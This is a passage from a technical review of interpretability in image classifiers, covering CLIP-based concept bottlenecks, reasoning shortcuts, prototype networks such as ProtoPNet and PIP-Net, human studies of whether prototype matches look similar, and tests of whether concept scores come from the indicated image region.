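Many bottleneck models take their concept labels from CLIP, so the accuracy of those labels depends on how well CLIP recognises a single attribute. In *Real Classification by Description*, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP bird photographs from CUB and six descriptions to choose from, such as a bird with red wings, green wings or purple wings. CLIP chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. When the descriptions were of shapes, it chose correctly 23% of the time. The same model can pick the right species out of 200 for about 63% of the photographs.

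GPT-4's vision model did far better, averaging 72% on colours, 74% on sizes and 81% on shapes. It may have had an advantage because GPT-4 also wrote the descriptions, for each species rather than each photograph. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that not all image-text models share CLIP's weakness.

When identifying birds, CLIP seems to get most of its accuracy from the species name. A large version of CLIP identified 64% of the birds when the descriptions included the name. When Baron and colleagues replaced the name with "bird" and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 20% with long descriptions and to 4% with short ones about single body parts. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result for everyday objects. Changing the adjectives in a description made little difference, while removing the class name lowered performance by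 up to 40.5 percentage points. Among the attributes tested in *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), CLIP handled colour best, shape and material less well, and size and position worst.

A classifier built on such scores can nevertheless be accurate. In *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier on CLIP's scores for the CUB attributes, and it identified 52.6% of the birds. They then gave the same classifier the true attributes, which should have helped if it had learned that a species has, say, a black tail and a hooked bill. Instead, accuracy fell to 8.0%, although a classifier trained on the true attributes reached 98.0%.

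Part of that fall may have occurred because the classifier was trained only on graded scores and then given zeros and ones. Its weights are better evidence. For each species, Yun and colleagues took as many of the highest-weighted attributes as the species really has. For the CLIP-based classifier, only 37.6% of these attributes belonged to the species, against 96.5% for the classifier trained on true attributes.

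*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs of this kind with expert labels on three datasets. The automatic labels could differ considerably from the experts' labels, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Models that predicted accurately did not reliably have good concepts. In one example, a model detects a necktie that isn't there and correctly concludes that the celebrity is a man. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes correcting automatic labels with a small number of human ones, which gives up some of the convenience that made CLIP attractive.

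### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Some models receive no concept labels. Neuro-symbolic models combine a network that predicts concepts with a fixed rule that computes the answer from them. The rule may not force the concepts to take on the right meaning, although designers have often assumed it would. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

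The usual example is addition, as in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025). The model sees two handwritten digits, such as a 3 and a 2, and during training it learns only that the answer is 5. The concepts are the two digits and the rule is that the answer is their sum. Suppose that the training pairs use the digits 1 to 4 and always combine an odd digit with an even one. The network could then learn to read them like this:

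| Digit in the image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The model reads a 3 and a 2 as 4 and 1, which also add up to 5. It reads a 1 and a 4 as 2 and 3, which again make 5. It reads every odd digit as one too high and every even digit as one too low. These errors cancel in every training pair, so the model gets the sums right even though it misreads every digit. But it gets the sum wrong when both digits are odd, a kind of pair it wasn't trained on. For a 3 and a 1, it answers 6.

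Adding one training example, two 3s with the answer 6, would have prevented this. A network that reads every 3 alike would then have to read them as 3, and the other sums would determine the remaining digits. So even when the rule is correct, whether the concepts get their proper meaning depends on which examples are in the data. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, answers alone cannot identify the correct concepts.

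*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a driving model confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car should stop for both, so the confusion isn't penalized in training. It would be dangerous in an ambulance, which may pass a red light but must not hit anyone. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) attributes the problem to a mismatch between training and expectation. The designers label a symbol "pedestrian" and expect it to mean that, but the model is trained only to drive correctly.

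Labels for each concept would rule out a complete swap like the one with the digits, but would not prevent leakage from something that nearly always accompanies the concept. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives the example of a "cow" concept that might come to include mountains because it was learned from photographs taken in Switzerland.

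### A causal definition of alignment

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) uses causal models to define what it would mean to separate one concept from another, such as a cow from mountains. It treats an image as the effect of factors such as wing pattern, tail colour and background. These factors can be correlated because they share a cause. For example, a bird's species influences both its wings and its tail. Factors still count as separate if one can change without changing the others, as when an artist paints stripes onto the wing in a photograph.

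A score is disentangled if it depends on at most one of these factors. To test a "striped wing" score, hold the wing pattern G fixed at some value g, then force all the other factors to new values o and see how far the score M moves. The measure takes the worst case over those other values and averages over the wing patterns:

average over g of [ max over o of d( p(M | do(G = g)), p(M | do(G = g, others = o)) ) ].

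Here do(G = g) means setting the factor to g, rather than selecting images where it happens to be g, and d measures how much the distribution of scores changes. The result is zero if only the wing pattern can change the score. Ordinary test photographs cannot establish this, because the wing and the rest of the bird vary together in them. Showing it requires edited or artificial images, or at least photographs of birds with unusual combinations of wing pattern and other features.

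Alignment is a stricter requirement than disentanglement. Imagine a score that depends only on the number of stripes but is high for none, low for one or two, and high again for many. Nothing else affects it, yet nobody would recognise it as "striped". Fokkema and colleagues write the relation between a person's concepts C and the learned scores M as

Cᵢ = Tᵢ(M_π(i)),

which says that each concept is a function T of exactly one score, and that π records which score belongs to which concept. They prove that, under certain conditions, a limited number of labelled examples is enough to find the right pairing. But the proof starts from a network whose variables already correspond one-to-one to the true factors. For photographs of birds, that is the hard part.

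The definition refers to a particular person. Marconato and colleagues argue that interpretability is inherently subjective. Their example is "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient. A familiar word can also mislead if the user attaches a different meaning to it than the people who labelled the data. CUB's labellers disagreed over red and rufous, so a "red belly" score can match one group's concept and not the other's.

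An explanation is only useful to someone who understands it, but that doesn't make everything about a concept's name a matter of opinion. Once someone has defined "striped wing", whether the score responds to the wing or to the breast is a fact about the model, and two users with different vocabularies should agree on it.

### Shorter lists, marked regions and stored examples

One remedy is to use a small bottleneck, since a large one can hide almost anything. Yan and colleagues searched a large pool of attributes written by GPT-3 for a few that separate the classes well. With 32 attributes, their model identified 60.3% of the CUB birds, not far below the 65.2% it reached with 312. Random phrases do badly at about this size, so a good result shows that the selection found useful directions. A person can also read 32 names, but reading thousands is hardly practical.

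This doesn't show that the scores measure the attributes. With CUB's list of 312 attributes, a classifier trained on the human yes-or-no labels was right 47.4% of the time, and one trained on CLIP's scores for those attributes was right 52.6%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the human labels are noisier. They may well be right, but CLIP's graded scores could also carry information about the species that is unrelated to the attribute, as the scores for "is a 4" carried information about whether a digit was odd or even.

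*AnyBottle* keeps only a few dozen concepts per task, few enough for an automated agent to check each proposed name by generating or editing images, for instance to find out whether a concept follows colour or shape. This is close to the causal test, and far more informative than noting which phrase has the highest CLIP similarity. The paper recommends that a human check the names afterwards. It also warns that the predictor may rely on a correctly named concept because of a coincidence in the training data.

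Another remedy ties each concept to a place in the image. Debole and colleagues describe vision-language-guided bottleneck models, which use Grounding DINO to draw a box around each concept it finds in the training images and discard doubtful detections. The training can also include cut-outs of the boxes, to make the concepts less dependent on the background. Labels based on these boxes are better grounded than labels based on the similarity between a phrase and a whole photograph. However, they still depend on the detector's accuracy, and this was the design that scored 0.04 on Elements. Drawing a box around the wing in training also does not ensure that the finished model relies on the wing.

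Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, try to make the meaning of a concept something that a user can look up. A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts. The model compares each part with a set of stored image parts, called prototypes, and gives it the concepts of the prototype it most resembles. A table lists every prototype with its concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then for this model "red" means

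looks like prototype 1, or looks like prototype 2.

Users can read the table and correct it. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong concept labels, so a picture of one digit might be listed as another. Correcting the faulty rows raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting the faulty prototypes had nearly the same effect. Correcting a row fixes the predictions for every image that resembles its prototype, whereas users of an ordinary bottleneck model correct one image's prediction at a time.

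The design also prevents some leaks of extra information. The model passes on only yes-or-no concepts. It recomputes each prototype's internal vector from the prototype's picture, so the vector cannot contain anything that the picture lacks. When it processes one part of an image, it blanks out the rest, so the hidden pixels cannot affect the result for that part, although the segmentation network uses the whole image to set the boundaries between parts. Task accuracy stayed close to that of a standard bottleneck model, at 99.7% against 99.6% on the digits, 63.4% against 63.6% on CUB, and 83.0% against 84.0% on celebrity faces.

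Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge that adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives people a longer table to check. The pictures can also mislead users. A user who sees two red objects assumes that they stand for redness, but a network computes the similarity and may be comparing something else. The problem is worst on CUB, where the model skips the segmentation and treats the whole photograph as one part. The prototype for "striped wing" is then a picture of an entire bird, and the user cannot tell from it whether the wing made a new photograph count as similar.

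## Prototype networks: whose similarity is measured

A prototype network explains its answers with examples instead of named concepts. It might identify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow and, as its reason, show the bird's head next to the head of another clay-colored sparrow from a training photograph. Nobody has to list concepts or label images with them. The human prior is the assumption, built into this form of explanation, that a person comparing the two patches will see the same resemblance that the network measured.

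Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. They wanted its explanations to resemble those of birders and radiologists, who often justify a difficult identification by comparing parts of the case with typical examples.

### From a photograph to a similarity score

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network, which turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a feature map, a 7 × 7 grid with a list of numbers at each location. Each location corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph. A prototype is a list of the same length, so it is a point in the same space. For CUB, ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, or 2,000 in all.

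For a location z and a prototype p, the network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and converts it into a similarity score:

s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The score is high when the distance is small and falls toward zero as the distance grows. The network computes this score at all 49 locations and keeps only the highest one for each prototype.

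In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If we ignore ε, a score of 3.954 means (d² + 1)/d² is about 52, so d² is about 0.02. The lower score corresponds to a d² of about 0.31. The distance d to the best match was therefore about four times as large for the Brewer's sparrow prototype as for the clay-colored sparrow prototype.

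A final layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds up the results for each species. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With only these two prototypes, the clay-colored sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 points and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

### What training rewards

Training begins by adjusting the image network and the prototypes together, with the final weights held fixed, to minimise

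classification loss + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep.

The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any location in a training photograph and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all the photographs. Reducing it gives every photograph at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost, Sep, is the same average for prototypes of the other species, with a minus sign, so reducing it pushes patches away from them. If a photograph's nearest correct prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1 and its nearest incorrect one is at 0.5, the photograph contributes 0.1 to Clst and −0.5 to Sep.

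So far, a prototype is only a point in the space and need not correspond to any picture. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species. They prove that, under certain conditions, this projection does not change a correct, confident prediction if the prototypes move only a little. The projection also gives each prototype a picture, which the program displays as a rectangle around the pixels that match the prototype most strongly. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue that such displays mislead viewers about where in the photograph a match comes from, which is a separate question from whether the two patches look alike.

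The last step of training adjusts the final weights. A penalty drives the negative ones towards zero, so the model relies mainly on what a bird resembles and less on what it does not.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six image networks. These versions classified 76% to 80% of cropped bird photographs correctly. Their accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same networks without prototypes.

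The explanation is faithful in one important respect, because the similarity scores determine the answer. But the only human judgments used in training are the species labels, and no part of the objective depends on whether people think two patches look alike. The cluster cost rewards anything that patches from the same species share and other species lack, whether that is a yellow wing bar or a texture no birder has noticed.

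### Similar to the network, similar to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state the assumption behind these explanations, which is that two image patches have similar internal vectors in a ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a human. They argue that ProtoPNet needs this to be interpretable, because the explanation shows two patches and leaves the viewer to work out why they match. If the patches match for a different reason than the viewer thinks, the viewer would have to interpret the vectors, which are as opaque as those of any other network.

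Hoffmann and colleagues tested both directions on CUB. To find patches that match for the network but not for people, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype matched a sensible place, for example a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In their examples, the head prototype then matched the stomach with a high score, and the network still named the right species.

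They also tested this on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each photograph, they tried to move the matches of the five most similar prototypes, and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one version of ProtoPNet and on 93.0% with another.

Deliberate noise can mislead most neural networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues do not find this result very surprising. Ordinary photographs do not contain such noise, so the test does not measure how often matches go wrong in normal use. It does show that a high similarity score does not guarantee a visible resemblance, because the score can depend on features that are too faint for people to see and have no human name.

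The test of the other direction is more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all their training photographs as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves artefacts that people barely notice. They trained the network on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together, then compared compressed and original versions of test photographs from those 100 species. In their examples, a patch that matched a prototype strongly in the compressed version matched it much more weakly in the original. The order of the best-matching prototypes also changed.

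The networks had learned to use the artefacts. They classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when the same species were compressed as in training, but only 45% to 50% when none were compressed. The higher figures are also a few points above those of ProtoPNets trained on normal photographs, probably because compression reveals which half of the species a bird belongs to. A user would see one bird's head matched with another's and could not tell that compression mattered. Data collected from several sources could cause the same problem, for example if most scans of one disease came from a particular machine.

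### Bird photographs and car prototypes

A prototype network can also be accurate when its prototypes have nothing to do with the task. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained a newer prototype network, ProtoViT, to identify the CUB birds. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar patch, as measured by the network, from a collection of car photographs, and trained the network a little further. The best of three versions identified 85.7% of the birds, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. The other two lost 2.5 and 6.7 percentage points. In one of the network's explanations, the main reason for identifying a bird as a least auklet, a small seabird, was that its eye resembled a car's headlight.

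The reason is probably the same as for the random concept directions that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested. Similarity scores for 2,000 patches can give the final layer a lot of information about a bird, whatever the patches show.

The choice of patches did matter somewhat. When Baniecki and Biecek used car photographs for the projection step during training, without searching for the best replacements, accuracy was only 69% to 77%. They also set out to manipulate the model, and a user would notice at once that the prototypes were cars. The experiment therefore doesn't show that prototypes from bird photographs are meaningless. But researchers can't settle that question by measuring accuracy, so they have to ask people.

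### What people see in the matches

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) did this in *HIVE*, a set of 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The studies tested four kinds of visual explanation, including ProtoPNet's. The participants were not bird experts and did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

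In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its prototypes and judged whether it was correct. For ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the incorrect ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had classified all of these photographs correctly, so the figure doesn't measure how well people can spot its mistakes.

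Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, almost zero. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found no statistically significant relationship, which they interpret as a gap between the model and people. The ProtoPNet result is weak evidence for such a gap, because the p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are those expected from comparing only ten items, presumably the ten prototypes in an explanation. With so few items, even a fairly strong relationship could easily miss significance.

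Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise HIVE in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They object that people use rating scales inconsistently, and that ProtoPNet's rectangles can include parts of the bird that played no role in the match. In their own study, they outlined the strongly matching area more closely and asked workers who had passed a qualification test to choose between pairs, or to answer "both" or "none". The study covered six prototype networks, trained on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

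| Method | Prototype is acceptable | Match looks similar | People predict the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

People accepted almost all of TesNet's prototypes as marking a relevant, identifying part of the subject, but they saw a similarity in fewer than half of its matches with new photographs. The other methods did worse. So even when a prototype clearly shows a beak, the network may not match it with beaks.

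The exact percentages depend on the question format. The instructions asked participants for the better of two pairs but also allowed them to answer "both", so some may have left out a reasonable match because the other was better. That could lower the similarity figures, but it can't be the whole explanation, since TesNet's prototypes scored 95% in much the same format.

The last column shows that people could usually predict the model's answer, even though most matches did not look similar to them. Each prototype came with its species number and a confidence level, and participants were instructed to look at these numbers. Someone could therefore do well without comparing any patches, by finding the species number that appeared most often near the top. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten most active prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer.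 People understood how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence, but they may not have understood the evidence itself. ProtoPool did badly because its prototypes can belong to several classes.

While preparing the study, Davoodi and colleagues noticed why a prototype network can be accurate even when its matches don't look alike to people. With only one prototype per class, TesNet was right about 88% of the time on seven classes of cats and dogs, although its matches looked very unlike their prototypes. Such a network classifies a photograph correctly if it places the photograph closer to the prototype of its own class than to the other six, even if a person would see no resemblance.

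In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) found that the more accurate of two prototype networks can have the less convincing prototypes. Both networks analyse electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. One learned its prototypes from labelled diagnoses, much as ProtoPNet does. The other, also called ProtoSSL, first learned 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled recordings by matching different ECGs from the same patient. Song and colleagues then assigned these prototypes to the diagnoses they best separated and replaced the prototypes with segments of real recordings.

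Seven final-year medical students judged both models on 20 recordings without knowing which model was which. They rated 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the model trained on labels. They found ProtoSSL's matches with the new recordings convincing 82.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the other model. But the model trained on labels was better at diagnosis, with an average AUC of 0.900 against 0.881.

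The group was small, but all seven students rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. The p-value for each comparison was 0.0156, the lowest the test can give with seven people. Both models had diagnosed all 20 recordings correctly, so the students were not simply reacting to errors. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels selects patterns that separate the diagnoses but are not always typical examples of them. Accuracy and clear prototypes need not conflict, however. A version of ProtoSSL trained further on the labels had the highest AUC of all, 0.911, but the students did not rate its prototypes.

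### Making the network less sensitive

One response to these findings is to train the network to ignore changes that people cannot see. Hoffmann and colleagues tried this for the noise by including photographs with similar noise in the training. Their attempts to move a match then succeeded on 34.0% of the photographs instead of 99.5% for one network, and on 27.0% instead of 93.0% for the other. But accuracy on normal photographs fell sharply, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. They used a fast form of this training. A more thorough form might reduce accuracy less, but they did not test that.

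The compression problem was easier to fix. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training photographs at random, so that compression no longer gave any information about the species. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs returned to 76–78%, and the similarity scores became much steadier, though some of the problem remained. This fix works only if someone already knows which irrelevant difference is in the data.

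Another approach leaves the network as it is and gives users more information about each match. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered the colour hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and measured how much the similarity score fell. If it falls from 4.0 to 1.5 when the texture is smoothed away, but only to 3.9 when the hue changes, the match depends mainly on texture. (These numbers are invented.)

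One of their examples is a prototype from a spotted catbird, a green bird with a dotted pattern. ProtoPNet matched it strongly with a patch from a bird of a different species and colour. A person would probably take the prototype to stand for green plumage. But changing the hue made little difference to the match, while texture, contrast and shape were important, which makes the match understandable. However, the method can only find reasons among the five properties it tests, and a label such as "texture" could cover both visible dots and compression artefacts.

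Users could also remove prototypes they find unconvincing. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), including several of ProtoPNet's creators, made this possible in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. They keep the image network and prototypes fixed and compute a set of models that differ only in their final weights and perform almost equally well. When a user rejects a prototype, the program looks for a model in this set that gives it a weight of zero, or reports that there is none. In tests on birds, cars and dogs, accuracy held up when the researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes.

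This is useful for removing a prototype that shows only background, for example. But the ease of removal also means that the explanation for an answer is only one of many that would have worked equally well. In one case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. Users also have to recognise which prototypes are bad. A head prototype that responds to compression artefacts looks fine, so users wouldn't think to remove it.

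### Training towards human similarity

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), tries to make the network's measure of similarity closer to people's during training. Nauta and colleagues trace the mismatch to the assumption that images of the same class should share prototypes. In their example, a class consists of pictures that contain a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's training pulls all these pictures towards the class's prototypes, so it may produce a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs. A user who is shown a picture of a dog as the prototype will then be puzzled when it matches a sun.

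PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it uses any class labels. At each location in an image, the network produces a list of probabilities, one for each prototype, which add up to 1. The program makes two altered copies of every training image, using only alterations after which people would still consider the copies similar. If z′ and z″ are the lists for the same patch in the two copies, the alignment loss is

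−log(z′ · z″),

averaged over all the patches. With two prototypes, for instance, the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) have a product of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the second list were (0.1, 0.9), the product would be 0.18 and the loss 1.71. The loss is zero only if both copies of the patch belong entirely to the same prototype.

The network could satisfy this by assigning every patch in every image to one prototype. A further loss prevents that by requiring each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of training images. Training on the class labels begins only after this stage. The final layer's weights are never negative and mostly zero, so a class's score is a short sum of the prototypes present.

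Human judgment enters through the choice of alterations. This mainly teaches the network to treat patches alike when people would see them as the same. It does much less to separate patches that look different to people, which can still share a prototype because the alignment loss never compares patches from different photographs. The loss that keeps all the prototypes in use makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and later training on class labels can change the prototypes again.

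Nauta and colleagues report that PIP-Net's prototypes correspond well to labelled object parts. They conclude that PIP-Net closes the gap between the network's similarity and people's, which is too strong for the evidence. A prototype that always falls on a wing matches people's labels for where the wing is, but the network may still be matching wings by a feature that people would not notice. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, observes that PIP-Net's explanations often show users prototypes that lack conceptual clarity.

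*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by learning the parts without class labels. The method assigns every location in an image to one of 1,024 learned parts, with at most 16 parts per image, and rebuilds the output of an existing image model, DINOv2, from this description. A classifier trained on the result was right 83.2% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. In a test of finding the same body part in other bird photographs, the method's first result was right more often than that of other methods trained without labels, by up to 5.9 percentage points. Pardyl and colleagues' user study also supported their finding that the parts are consistent from image to image.

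Many researchers still do not ask people whether the matches look similar. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) presents a prototype network whose matches score as more similar than those of earlier models on two automatic measures designed to approximate human perception. It acknowledges that human judgments would be the ideal test, but says they were not collected for reasons of feasibility. Kim and colleagues paid 50 participants about $70 in total for one of their studies, but they say the real obstacle is the time and expertise needed to design a study.

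## Whether the evidence comes from the part indicated

When ProtoPNet matches a bird's head with a stored prototype, it draws a rectangle around the head. When a concept bottleneck model outputs "black legs", users assume that the evidence came from the legs. Both explanations imply that the evidence came from the part indicated, which can be false even if the head looks like the prototype or the legs really are black.

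*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) calls this requirement locality. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not change the concept's score. For a concept such as a bird's overall size, the region is the whole bird, so the requirement excludes no part of the bird.

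Locality is different from leakage, which concerns the information a score carries. Suppose the birds with black legs in some collection of photographs are exactly the birds with black bills. A "black legs" score computed only from the bill would carry no more information than the true concept does, so there would be no leakage, but the score would not be local because none of its evidence would come from the legs.

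### Maps of the pixels behind a score

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel contributed to a score. The simplest kind measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. In one of several examples from Margeloiu and colleagues, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. They also mapped "leg colour" with three methods, and none of the maps highlighted the legs in either the jointly or the independently trained model, so the task loss cannot be the whole cause.

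In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between the most important pixel for a concept and the labelled position of the body part. The distance averaged around 100 pixels in photographs 299 pixels wide. The maps often highlighted the bird's eye, whatever the concept was.

But saliency maps are unreliable. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, cite earlier findings that some maps barely depend on the network's weights and that people can change a map without changing the prediction. In Furby and colleagues' measurements on a single model, one popular method put the most important pixel about a third farther from most body parts than two other methods did, so at least some of that distance must come from the method.

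### Covering the part

A more direct test is to cover the part and see whether the score changes. Raman and colleagues blacked out the area around one body part at a time. If a model's concept scores are local, covering the tail should change the "tail colour" score a lot, and covering the head should not change it at all. The table gives the average change in a concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls. The artificial pictures contain triangles and squares.

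| Images and model | Concept's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Artificial, standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial, concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On birds, it made almost no difference which part Raman and colleagues covered. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail blacked out, and they conclude that it predicts the colour from the body or head. Filling the area with an average colour instead of black gave similar results.

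The standard model did much better on the artificial pictures, where the shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another. So the architecture can produce fairly local scores when the data contain no other clues. Even there, an adversarial search for the most damaging changes outside the region could move a score from one end of the scale to the other. This is a failure of locality by Raman and colleagues' definition, but the search could produce pictures unlike any in the data, and the masking test is a better guide to ordinary use.

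They also suggest using concept embedding models, partly because their scores change less, but this advice seems mistaken. A "tail colour" score that hardly changes when the tail disappears depends little on the tail, and on the artificial pictures the embedding model was much worse at distinguishing the right region from the wrong one. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the bird results the same way, and their own test supports them. When they blurred the relevant body part in bird photographs, the concept embedding model's score fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would have given a user little idea why.

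### What better labels can do

The bird labels may explain these results. CUB's voted labels cover hidden parts too, so training rewards a model for inferring their colour from something else. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the cards, and the task was to name the poker hand.

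When any of the 52 cards could appear with any other, 70–80% of the positive relevance for most cards fell on the correct card. For an ordinary network without concept labels, the figure was 30–40%, about what it would be if relevance were spread evenly over three cards. In another version, the cards appeared only in fixed hands of three. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so a network could not learn from the data which was which. Most of the maps no longer highlighted the right card, although concept accuracy was 99.99%. Two of the exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, each of which appeared in two hands.

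This experiment also answers part of the objection to saliency maps. The method Furby and colleagues used on the cards also gave the distances of around 100 pixels on birds. It can evidently find local evidence when a model uses it, so the bird maps probably reflect more than noise.

Real images were harder. For chest X-rays labeled individually, different concepts produced different maps, and many of the highlighted areas overlapped outlines drawn by radiologists. But even for the best concept, less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the outline. When the researchers gave all images of a class the same labels, the maps for different concepts highlighted mostly the same pixels.

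Saralajew and colleagues found a similar partial improvement on birds. Their patch-based model relied on the head to judge other parts. They didn't need saliency maps because they could look up which patch of 33 by 33 pixels each score came from. With voted labels, the patch was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With each photograph's own labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body. These better labels reduced the reliance on the head, but the patch was still close to the correct part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

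Using small patches also lowered concept accuracy, from 95.8% to 90.4%. A linear classifier could identify 72% of the birds from the concept scores of a network that saw the whole photograph, but only 43% from the patch model's scores. Some of the lost information was probably unrelated to the named concepts, but a small patch can also miss a real shape or pattern.

Another possible remedy is to label the positions of parts in the training photographs. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, built a model with a separate unit for each of 12 body parts and allowed "wing colour" to read only from the wing unit. Without labelled positions, the units pointed at the right part 8.0% of the time. Labelling 27 training photographs raised this to 52.8%, and labelling all of them raised it to 70.4%. Species accuracy hardly depended on where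 the units pointed, rising only from 86.4% to 88.9%.

Ramachandram argues that a wing-colour score in this model cannot use the beak unit, whatever happens in training. That is correct, but the wing unit takes its features from DINOv3, an image network that has already processed the whole photograph, so the features at the wing may contain information about the beak.

### How a transformer mixes patches

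DINOv3 is a vision transformer, a kind of network that cuts an image into small square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a series of blocks. In each block, self-attention lets every token take in information from every other:

new information for token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Here vⱼ is the information token j provides, and aᵢⱼ is the weight token i gives it. The network computes each weight from how well the two tokens match, and the weights for each i add up to 1. Suppose a leg token gives 0.6 of its weight to leg patches and 0.4 to the breast. Two fifths of the new information it receives in that block then comes from the breast. In the next block, the breast tokens it draws on already contain information from the head, and large transformers have dozens of blocks. The leg token keeps its position in the grid, so a map of the image will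 still place it on the leg.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much of the rest of an object ends up in the features of one part. Metonymy is the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another related to it, as "the crown" does for the monarchy. They trained linear classifiers to predict attributes from the features of a single part, then compared the correct part with the others:

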